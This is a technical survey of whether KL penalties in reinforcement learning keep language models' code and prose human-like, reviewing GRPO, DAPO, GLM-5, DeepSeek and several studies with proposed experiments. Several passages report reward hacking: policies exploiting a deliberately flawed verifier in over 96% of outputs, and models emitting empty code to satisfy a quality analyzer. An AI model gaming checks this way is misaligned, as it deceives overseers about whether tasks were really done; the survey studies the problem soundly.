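GLM-5's developers removed the KL term from the stage that trains reasoning on mathematics, science, code and tool use. (The β = 2 in their formula is not a KL coefficient. It limits how far the training software's probabilities may differ from those of the software that generates rollouts.) In a later stage, which trains general behavior, they used responses by human experts as anchors for style, because they had observed that optimizing on model-written responses alone leads to recognizable "model-like" patterns, which are often verbose and formulaic. The team therefore dropped the reference model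 as an anchor and later found that it needed a human one, but the later stage covers writing, conversation and translation, so this is evidence about prose rather than code.

KL divergence returns in GLM-5's final stage, which is meant to recover skills that the policy lost along the way. Checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers, and each token that the policy writes gets the advantage

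$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

This advantage averages to the negative of the reverse KL divergence between policy and teacher at that position. A KL penalty measures the same divergence, but here there is no test reward to weigh against it.

*DeepSeek-V4* goes further in this direction. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist for each domain with SFT and GRPO, keeping the settings close to those of its earlier models. It gives no value of β for this stage. Its description of low-precision training mentions reference models alongside teachers, which suggests that the specialists still had a KL term. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by minimizing

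$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This stage entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for V3.2. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position, because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

The formula resembles a KL penalty with several references, but it has almost the opposite effect on style. An ordinary penalty keeps the policy close to a model from before reinforcement learning. Here the coding specialist has already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the final model learns to reproduce the specialist's style, including any drift away from human conventions that occurred while the specialist learned to pass tests.

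The table compares these recipes. For GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 it covers only the reinforcement learning stages described above, and not the distillation that follows.

| Recipe | Task | β | Reference | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics, code, logic | 0.001 | Policy, copied every 400 steps | None given with the settings |
| Zhang and Ba | Mathematics, search | Small, above 0 | Moving average of the policy | Better scores; prevents collapse |
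| *DAPO* | Mathematics | 0 | None | Long reasoning diverges anyway |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Science and mathematics exams | 0 | None | Memory |
| Song and colleagues | Repository issues | 0 | None | More aggressive optimization |
| Cursor | Software engineering | Not given | Not given | Keeps the term as regularization |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Mathematics, science, code, tools | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
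| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialists | One domain each, including code | Not given | Not given | Follows earlier DeepSeek settings |

None of the reasons in the last column concerns code style. Most of these teams were trying to raise benchmark scores, and a penalty that slightly lowers accuracy but keeps names readable would look purely harmful on those benchmarks.

### Evidence for keeping some penalty

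When training V3.2, DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL regularization, and that in some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can work better. It published no figure for code. The finding still weakens the case for following DAPO in dropping the penalty for code training, since all of DAPO's experiments were in mathematics.

Zhang and Ba found that training collapsed without a small positive β when they updated all of a model's parameters. This can't be a general rule, because DAPO and GLM-5 trained much larger models without the KL penalty, though their other changes to GRPO may have kept training stable. Rastogi and colleagues also trained without the penalty, for about 6,000 steps, but they updated only the small LoRA matrices. When progress stalled, they averaged several earlier checkpoints, which may also have limited how far the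 policy moved.

Whether the KL penalty helps or hurts can depend on the model. In the mathematics experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, GRPO's usual penalty helped the 4-billion-parameter model but hurt the 30-billion-parameter one.

*The Choice of Divergence*, by Li and colleagues, argues for a different kind of regularization toward the base model. It adds a divergence term to keep reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from reducing the variety of a model's solutions. The options include forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the trained and base models from an even mixture of both.

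Unlike the usual penalty, forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so a team can generate these before training, store them with their probabilities, and then remove the reference model from memory. The stored outputs still contain conventions that the policy has stopped using, unlike the rollouts that GRPO's penalty relies on.

The stored programs could come from people instead of the reference model. Minimizing forward KL toward human code is the same as maximizing the probability the policy gives to human programs, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. CompCoder did something similar in 2022, returning to human code between rounds of reinforcement learning.

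## What limits drift when there is no penalty

GRPO in Hugging Face's TRL library sets β to 0 by default, according to the *TRL documentation*, so there is no KL penalty and the objective doesn't include the original model. The policy may still stay fairly close to that model because it learns from its own outputs, updates in small steps, and often stops learning from problems it has solved.

### Learning from the policy's own programs

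SFT trains a model on examples even if it would never have written them. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own examples, so an update can directly reinforce only habits that appear in the rollouts. Li and colleagues' loop generated about 786,000 programs. If a habit appears in one program in a million and this rate stays constant, it has about a 54% chance of appearing during the run. A habit found in 1% of programs appears about ten times in every batch. The policy is therefore unlikely to pick up an entirely foreign style, but an uncommon habit can still become common.

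The updates are also small. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 768 steps would move a parameter by no more than about 0.0008. This limits drift only weakly, because tiny changes to billions of parameters can add up to a large change in the output.

Success limits further drift, because the test reward has no effect on problems where all 16 rollouts pass. But this limit takes effect late in training. If each attempt passes 90% of the time, all 16 pass in only 19% of groups; at a 99% pass rate, all 16 pass in 85%. In the softmax example, the odds of clean to terse code had risen from 3:1 to about 7.5:1 by the time half of the programs passed. Training on harder problems can also keep changing the style of code for solved ones, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

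### Reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns a new task by SFT and by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The SFT runs trained on correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and a GPT-4 model for chemistry. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python functions.

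As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new skill only by losing much of the model's earlier abilities, especially when the new skill was mathematics. The learning rates overlapped, at 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO and 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, so smaller steps alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A curve fitted to forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image experiment it explained 96%, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved.

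The image experiment resembles coding style in that several answers were equally good. A small network was given handwritten digits, and any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so for a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. GRPO moved the network less far from its original distribution of answers than SFT on arbitrary labels did. But SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to that distribution caused less forgetting than GRPO, which suggests that GRPO had drifted more than the task required.

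The source of the examples seems to determine how much the model drifts. On the chemistry questions, a simple method that learned only from the policy's own correct answers drifted about as little as GRPO. SFT drifted much more, and so did a method that learned from both right and wrong answers by other models.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. For code, that policy is the reference distribution restricted to passing programs, so the odds of clean to terse code would stay at 3 to 1 without any penalty.

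The proof assumes that each update fits the policy almost perfectly to its current successful outputs before the policy generates new ones. Ordinary training takes a small step and then samples again, which is how the odds in the softmax example reach 65 to 1. A policy that always passes and has those odds is 2.75 nats from the reference, compared with 2.53 for the closest policy that always passes. Reinforcement learning can therefore end up very near the smallest possible divergence and still almost eliminate a style.

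### A weaker link between divergence and forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the knowledge benchmark with SFT raised its score there by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Training it with GRPO raised the benchmark score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

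These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting in every case except with the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore wasn't the main reason that GRPO forgot so little.

Chen and colleagues found a less regular relation between KL divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation. On the knowledge benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 48.4 after imitating a larger model's answers and 39.3 after imitating its own, yet it forgot less in the first case (28.9 points against 34.6). Each divergence was estimated from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the irregularity.

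Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate correct answers sampled from its original version, and it forgot a surprising amount. Such answers follow the closest distribution to the original that always succeeds, so by the argument in *RL's Razor*, a model that learned this distribution exactly should have drifted very little. But the model had at most five answers per prompt, and it probably learned those particular answers instead of the distribution. Forgetting was mild or absent when Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. Examples seem to limit drift only if they keep coming from the current policy or a recent copy of it.

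Neither study measured coding style or trained a model to write programs. HumanEval scores functions by running tests, so a model could replace every descriptive name with a single letter and keep its score. It is reasonable to infer that reinforcement learning will usually change a model's style less than SFT on another model's code would, but the change may not be small. The lowest divergence that Chen and colleagues list for a GRPO run is 0.4 nats. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality still allows the share of programs with a given habit to change by up to 45 percentage points.

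Their closest evidence on style comes from prose. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of conversational answers, Llama-3.1-8B originally won 41.6% of comparisons against GPT-4. After training on the arithmetic puzzle, it won 0.0% with SFT and 42.0% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the puzzle therefore did not ruin the model's conversational answers, though their style could have changed without lowering the win rate.

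### A steady KL curve can hide a change of style

In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert presents a longer run that applied GRPO directly to the pretrained OLMo-2-7B, with β = 0, for about a million rollouts. The reward climbed throughout. The logged KL divergence from the original model rose at first and then fluctuated, which Lambert describes as a healthy shape.

This run shows that the KL divergence doesn't have to keep growing when there is no penalty. The policy may still have been changing, because the KL divergence measures only distance from the reference. If the reference model comments half of its programs, a policy that comments 90% of them and a policy that comments 10% are both 0.37 nats away. Real code varies in many such ways, and the KL divergence can stay flat while one habit becomes more common and another less common.

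Clipping can't keep the style from drifting either, because it limits each update relative to the policy just before it. If a token's probability starts at 0.1 and rises by a factor of 1.2 in each update, it passes 0.9 on the 13th update, or on the ninth if it rises as fast as DAPO's looser limit allows. At a factor of 1.2, the KL divergence from the starting policy for this one choice is only 0.002 nats after the first update but 1.7 nats after 12.

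According to Lambert, some newer recipes for agents replace clipping with a rule that drops tokens from the update when the policy in training has moved too far from the one that generated the rollouts. This helps on long tasks, where the two policies can differ a lot. Like clipping, though, it measures distance from a recent policy, so small changes can still accumulate. In TMax, a recipe for command-line agents that Lambert worked on, a small KL penalty toward the original model made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0.

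### How a habit spreads without its own reward

Style can drift even if the reward ignores it. Suppose 8 of 16 programs for a problem pass, so passing programs have an advantage of +1 and failing ones −1. Of the 8 programs that use helper functions, 6 pass, while only 2 of the 8 without helpers pass. The programs with helpers have an average advantage of +0.5, and those without average −0.5.

The update will tend to make helper functions more common, whether they caused the programs to pass or only happened to appear in the more careful attempts. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, it may also write helper functions where they are useless or harmful. Similarly, a policy that fixes bugs could shift toward large rewrites if they happened to pass more often.

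Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this kind in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write tools for solving reasoning problems. Each tool had a Python function and a schema, a structured description of the function's name and parameters. Another model saw only the schema and used it to call the function on test questions. If the schema named a function that the code didn't define, the tool was unusable and got no reward from the questions.

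In an early version of the training, tools with several helper functions answered more test questions at steps 3 to 5. The policy then started writing elaborate sets of helpers, often omitting the function named in the schema. In one example, the schema referred to `find_lcm`, but the code had no top-level function of that name.

| Step | Wrong function name | Wrong parameters | Average test score |
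|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 11.5% | 0.386 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.557 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.662 |
| 6 | 13.5% | 10.4% | 0.500 |
| 7 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.332 |

At step 6, the tools that could still be called answered an average of 5.26 of 8 questions, almost as many as the 5.44 at step 5. The average score fell almost entirely because of tools that no longer matched their schemas. Tam and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to associate helper functions with high reward and also used them in tools where they caused failures.

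This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few steps of one run, and Tam and colleagues did not run a version that broke the association. Helper functions also earned some direct reward, because a judging model scored the code as well and its instructions favored "well-decomposed functions". The judge's rules gave partial credit to tools with the wrong function name, although the paper is inconsistent about whether such tools reached the judge. The case therefore shows that a habit spread beyond the programs where it worked, but not that the reward for correctness alone made it spread.

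The run may also have had a KL penalty. Tam and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their final system but don't restate the coefficient for this earlier version. Thinking Machines, which offers a model-training service, calls 0.01 "light regularization" in its documentation. If the share of tools with helper functions rose from 20% to 90%, this change alone would add about 1.15 nats of divergence and reduce the reward by 0.011 at that β. The main reward for writing tools averaged just over 2 at steps 3 to 5, so even a slight association between helper functions and success could outweigh the penalty.

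Tam and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the reward. They made the judge give a score of zero whenever the named function was missing, and rewrote its instructions so that it marked down code whose helper functions did the named function's work.

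## Experiments on whether the penalty keeps output human-like

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, ran the most direct test so far of whether a KL penalty keeps a model's output human-like. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations, trained them further by reinforcement learning with different KL coefficients, and measured how closely the outputs still resembled the demonstrations. They did this only for stories and a numerical task, and their one experiment on code style, which concerns bug fixing, had no KL penalty.

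### Bug fixing with tests and a discriminator

The bug-fixing data come from RunBugRun, a collection of competitive programming submissions. Each example has a problem statement, a buggy program, unit tests and the fix a person wrote. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 examples for training and 500 for testing, and no problem appeared in both sets. They measured style by edit size, the number of tokens a fix inserts into or deletes from the buggy program.

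They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways, including SFT on the human fixes and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), here GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every test. Their own method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the test reward by the output of a discriminator, a second copy of the language model that estimates the probability that a person wrote the fix. The discriminator receives the problem, the buggy program and the proposed fix, but not the policy's reasoning. It is trained alongside the policy to distinguish human fixes from the policy's passing fixes.

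RLVR and VARL were the most accurate methods, with VARL raising accuracy from 50% to 65%. RLVR made extremely large edits even though the model was instructed not to rewrite everything from scratch. VARL's edit sizes closely followed the human distribution. SFT also made small edits but did little to improve accuracy, as did a version of VARL that used only the discriminator.

In one published example, the program stores nothing in the variable that should hold a sorted list, and it uses Python's exclusive-or operator instead of the power operator. The SFT model corrected only the operator. The RLVR model replaced the program with a new function that used a different calculation, which was also wrong. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and kept the original variable names and loop, though it spread the last statement over several lines.

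The RLVR result shows how far tests alone can push a policy from human editing habits. Damani and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to 0 for all the bug-fixing runs, so the result doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented this. The policies also started from the instruction-tuned model instead of the SFT model, since the human fixes contain no reasoning for a model to imitate.

A short calculation suggests why the discriminator had so much influence. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of a program among human solutions and $q(y)$ its probability among the policy's passing programs. The best possible discriminator outputs

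$$D(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + q(y)}$$

If the policy matches people exactly, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and each passing program receives a reward of 0.5. If people write three clean programs for every terse one but the policy has collapsed onto terse programs, each passing terse program gets 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The collapse therefore lowers the reward by 0.3 per passing program. In the earlier example, the KL penalty for the same collapse was 0.0014 at β = 0.001, about 200 times smaller. A passing clean program would now get a reward of 1, so training pushes the policy strongly back toward the clean style, provided that clean programs still appear in its rollouts.

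This kind of training is harder to keep stable. Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the policy, mixed old outputs into its training data, and stopped updating it whenever its accuracy rose above 80%.

### Human-likeness at three KL coefficients

SFT and RLVR have complementary weaknesses, so one alternative to VARL is to fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then apply RLVR with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues tested this on stories and a numerical coding task, with β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01. This setup is close to the best case for the hypothesis that the penalty keeps output human-like, because the starting model has just learned from demonstrations of the same task.

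The story model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 25,000 examples that pair a writing prompt from Reddit with a human story. The reward came from another language model, which judged whether the policy's story was better than the human one. The experiment therefore tested prose under a learned reward. To measure human-likeness, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories on 15 features, such as tone, pacing and amount of dialogue, and compared how often each label appeared with how often it appeared in human stories.

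A larger β kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the gain in reward. Without a penalty, the policy won more comparisons, but its stories were less like human writing. Even at β = 0.01, the policy's stories were less human-like than VARL's. In the main comparison, more than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than RLVR did.

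The penalty therefore had the expected effect, but it was weak. The reference model may be part of the reason. SFT had moved the model's stories further from the human distribution of features, because they lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops. So fine-tuning on human examples doesn't guarantee a human-like reference, and a penalty toward this model also preserves its faults.

In the numerical task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to combine three or four integers to reach a target and return its answer as code. The verifier had a deliberate flaw that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. The 15,000 demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and about 10% exploited the flaw. With RLVR, the rate of exploitation stayed above 96% at every β. With VARL it was 1%, and the share of problems the model actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

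The closed-form optimum does not predict such a complete failure. Suppose the SFT model gamed the verifier in 10% of its outputs, as its demonstrations did, and solved the problem honestly in 20%. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy would keep the ratio of gamed to honest solutions at 1 to 2. But gaming works on every problem, while only 22% of the honest attempts succeed. If training could change only how often the policy games the verifier, the best policy would game it almost always at β = 0.01 and more than 99% of the time even at β = 0.1. Limiting gaming to half of the outputs would require a β of about 0.35. The values that Damani and colleagues tried were probably much too small for this task.

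The experiments have other limits. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest β was a quarter of the one in *DeepSeekMath*. The demonstrations for the numerical task came from a model, so they are weak evidence of human norms. VARL's gaming rate was also well below the demonstrations' 10%, so it did not reproduce them faithfully. Less gaming is desirable, but the same effect could remove an uncommon human coding habit. Most importantly for coding style, nobody varied β in the bug-fixing experiment, where human fixes and a measure of style were both available.

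### Does the penalty fail because it works on tokens?

Damani and colleagues explain their results by saying that KL constrains a model token by token, while style and structure are properties of whole sequences. An output that games the verifier can still have low KL divergence if it reuses many of the SFT model's tokens and local patterns.

The observation about low divergence is plausible, but the distinction between tokens and sequences doesn't explain it. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

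$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t(y)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t(y)$ is the divergence between the two models' predictions for token $t$, given the tokens of $y$ before it. The token divergences add up to exactly the sequence divergence. If a policy goes from gaming the verifier in 10% of outputs to doing so in 96%, this change contributes 2.05 nats whether one measures it over tokens or over whole programs. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.02 for a change that greatly increases the reward.

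A better explanation is that KL divergence weights every change by its probability, regardless of how much it matters to a reader. If the reference model gives a variable a one-letter name in 10% of programs and the policy does so in 90%, this adds 1.76 nats. A switch from `items` to `elements` with the same frequencies adds just as much, although few readers would mind it. Repeating a name adds almost nothing, as with a rambling comment, so nearly all of the divergence comes from the first use of `x` even if a reader has to work out what it means on fifty lines.

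*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a real program. It compares a model's token probabilities with those of a copy given another correct solution to the same graph problem, one that uses a different algorithm. The divergence is close to zero on indentation, parentheses, simple assignments and generic loops, and high where the two algorithms differ. This illustrates how a few decisions can account for much of the difference between two distributions over programs, although the comparison does not measure divergence from a frozen reference model.

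The discriminator in VARL looks at whole sequences, but that doesn't solve this problem. The best possible discriminator also depends only on probabilities, so it too would react to `elements` if people rarely used that name. However, a designer can choose which features the discriminator sees. On stories, Damani and colleagues gave it short summaries of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When they gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, the policy's stories fluctuated in length, and the reward was lower. The full-text discriminator also judged whole sequences, so the improvement with summaries must have come from selecting the features that matter.

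VARL's other advantage is that it can impose a larger penalty. Its discriminator can remove almost the entire reward for a correct answer, while a KL penalty at β = 0.01 subtracts 0.02 from the reward when the model shifts completely to gaming.

The distinction between tokens and sequences matters in one respect, because GRPO's penalty, unlike PPO's, ignores how each token affects later drift. One experiment suggests that the choice between the two penalties can determine whether the model keeps a format.

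### Code formats under PPO and GRPO

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) varied β and tracked the format of models' answers, some of which were code. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch so they would know exactly which formats the models had seen. One dataset, TinyGSM, contains solutions to arithmetic word problems, each written as a Python function with a fixed name and a docstring that repeats the question. A second dataset contains shorter code between special tags, and a third contains ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models on grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer.

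With PPO and β = 0.001, a model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the training problems. Removing the penalty gave similar results on the mixtures tested without it. With β = 0.01, the model still preferred TinyGSM but continued to write some answers in prose. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with β = 0.001. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right stayed stable with β = 0.01 but fell slightly by the end of training with β = 0.001.

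GRPO with β = 0.01 still converged on the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because their PPO adds the penalty to the reward, while their GRPO puts k3 in the loss. This explanation fits the fact that k3 pulls more weakly against patterns that are rare in the reference model. GRPO also divides the test reward by its standard deviation, which may have weakened the penalty further. However, GRPO was less stable in these runs, so the placement of the penalty is not the only possible cause.

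A test reward can make a model's code more uniform without leading it to the most accurate format. In one pretraining mixture, the model began with 62% of its answers in tagged code and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and ended up using TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of tagged code in pretraining, the initial shares were similar, but the model converged on tagged code. TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell after the model switched to tagged code.

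In another run, Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model only on TinyGSM. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly copied the question into the docstring, left out additional comments and used one kind of quotation mark for docstrings. The choice of quotation mark can't affect the answer, so this stylistic habit clearly spread without a reward of its own. They did not vary β in this test.

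Even the β sweep is weak evidence about human norms, since other language models wrote all three datasets of solutions. The formats also differ much more than two people's Python usually does. Still, the results show that increasing β from 0.001 to 0.01 can preserve some variety with little loss of accuracy, at least for a very small model trained with PPO.

### Reverse KL and the range of SQL solutions

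In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues argue that the usual reverse KL penalty itself narrows the range of a model's solutions. Their alternative, DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL), first has the original model answer each training question eight times. Questions it almost always gets right go into an easy set, and harder ones go into a hard set. The policy trains on the hard set without any penalty, while on the easy set it trains only to stay close to the original model's stored correct answers, as measured by forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

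Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model writes SQL database queries and a program checks the results. They also tested the trained models on Spider, another SQL benchmark, and on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of questions solved. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per question.

| Training | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
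|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The reverse KL run used DAPO's settings with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, so it should be compared with DAPO. Adding the penalty raised the 16-attempt score on both SQL benchmarks, which means reverse KL preserved more of the model's range on SQL than no penalty did. This contradicts the simple claim that reverse KL causes the narrowing. Adding the penalty also lowered the mathematics score by about four points. Training included no mathematics tasks, so the penalty was never computed on them.

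Results from training on mathematics were also mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average success rate over multiple attempts was 68.0% with either reverse KL or DAPO, and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon divergence. Llama's was 49.6% with reverse KL, 51.8% with GRPO without a penalty, and 54.4% with forward KL. None of the methods matched the original Llama model's 55.1%.

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence did best overall, but those runs also rehearsed stored correct answers and removed the easy questions from reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. The rehearsal may matter more than the choice of divergence. When Li and colleagues rehearsed only the 692 questions that the model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, about 8% of the data, the 16-attempt score with Jensen–Shannon divergence was 73.5% on BIRD and 87.2% on Spider.

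A smaller experiment came closer to measuring style. Li and colleagues built a model that solved SQL questions in five styles, each recognizable from how the answer began. They sampled 32 answers to each question. The original model used all five styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers were in a single style, while training with forward KL preserved considerably more variety.

This is the best evidence, in a coding task, that the usual penalty can fail to preserve a mixture of styles. At the closed-form optimum, styles that succeed equally often keep their original proportions, so either some styles succeeded more often or training didn't reach the optimum. Li and colleagues don't report how a run without a penalty behaved, so we can't tell whether reverse KL caused the collapse or was only too weak to stop it. On BIRD, raising its coefficient above 0.02 made the model learn no better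 than it did with DAPO.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to vary β under test rewards and measure the naming, comments, layout or edit size of the resulting code. Existing work covers only parts of this. For example, Shah and colleagues' code-reasoning experiment compared forms of the penalty at a single β and measured accuracy. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) identifies excessive editing as a problem in code repair trained with GRPO, but addresses it by changing the reward.

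Bug fixing is the best task for the missing experiment, because the buggy program provides a fixed point of comparison and edit size has a validated measure. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in working programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. They define the excess edit distance of a fix $M$ as

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where $C$ is the buggy program, $G$ is the smallest repair and $d$ is the share of tokens that differ. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing fixes without knowing which model wrote them. Where most of them preferred one fix as easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess distance 95% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only for correctness had an average excess of 0.189. Its fixes changed far more than they needed to, so there is plenty of room for a penalty to help.

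The experiment could use the human fixes in RunBugRun in place of $G$. A team would first fine-tune a model on these fixes and check that its edit sizes, names and comments match those of human fixes it was not trained on. Without this check, the reference model could be the cause of a failure, as it may have been with the stories. The model would write each fix directly, without reasoning, because the human examples contain none. Reinforcement learning would then start from this model and also use it as the frozen reference.

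The experiments need to include values of β well above 0.01. Suppose the reference model rewrites the whole program in 10% of its fixes, and rewriting raises the pass rate by five percentage points. If training can change only how often the policy rewrites, the best policy rewrites in 94% of fixes at β = 0.01 but only 15% at β = 0.1. A sweep that stopped at 0.01 would make the penalty look useless because it would miss the range where the penalty works. Values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would cover this range. One set of runs would add k1 to the reward, which gives the exact gradient on average, and a second would use k3 in the loss to show what ordinary GRPO does.

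Three other comparisons would help to explain the result.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Start from the instruction-tuned model and use it as the reference | Does the penalty preserve human style, or only the style of whatever model it starts from? |
| Match each penalized run with an earlier checkpoint of the β = 0 run that has the same pass rate | Does the penalty protect style, or only slow down training? |
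| Train with VARL and no KL penalty | How human-like can the fixes become at that pass rate? |

The second comparison is especially important because a policy with a large β may look more human simply from having learned less. In that case, stopping the unpenalized run early would work just as well, without a reference model.

The team should measure style only on fixes that pass, and compare runs only on bugs that all of them solve. It should also compare the full distribution of each style measure with the human one, since a policy could match the average human edit size while making every edit the same size. With 500 test bugs and one fix for each, the measured rate of a habit that occurs in 20% of fixes has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so detecting small differences would take several fixes per bug. Each setting also needs several random seeds, because runs with identical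 settings can end in different styles, as happened when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to pick 1 or 2. Reporting the final KL divergence along with β would let other teams compare their own runs with these.

Developers should make the final judgment, without knowing which fixes came from people. For prose, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports human ratings of a model's answers at different KL coefficients. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. That model was trained with a learned reward, so the best coefficient may be different when the reward comes from unit tests.

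The hypothesis predicts that fixes become more human-like as β rises, even at equal pass rates, mainly when the reference model has learned from human fixes. If the penalty preserves the styles of both reference models equally well, it works, but whether the output is human-like depends on the choice of reference. If unpenalized checkpoints look just as human-like at the same pass rate, the penalty affects style only by slowing training.

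## Combining the penalty with direct rewards for code quality

A team that wants a particular coding style can also measure it and add the score to the reward. Suppose that program $y$ earns $T(y)$ from its tests and $w\,Q(y)$ for quality, where $Q$ is a score between 0 and 1, for example from a linter, and $w$ is its weight. For two programs that both pass, the optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies their reference odds by

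$$e^{w\,[Q(y_1) - Q(y_2)]/\beta}$$

This is the same effect that let a bonus of 0.05 make terse code dominant, but here the team uses it on purpose. The reference model no longer has to supply the style, and the KL penalty now limits how far the policy can exploit the faults in $Q$.

A short argument shows how tight that limit is. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ scores at least as well as the reference model, which pays no penalty, so

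$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R]$$

If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 1/β nats. This bound is 10 nats at β = 0.1 but 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, which hardly limits the policy.

### Rewarding quality alone

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that when the reward ignored the tests in early experiments, their model learned to output empty code or only comments, in which an analyzer finds no defects. They then built REAL, a PPO system that rewards both quality and passing tests, and compared it with training on each reward alone. The table shows the percentage of 519 Python problems on which Qwen2.5-Coder passed the tests or the quality check, which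 used mypy, a tool that finds type errors and missing type annotations.

| Reward | 0.5B model: tests | 0.5B model: quality | 7B model: tests | 7B model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 59.0 | 15.8 |
| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 15.0 |
| Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 56.5 | 94.4 |
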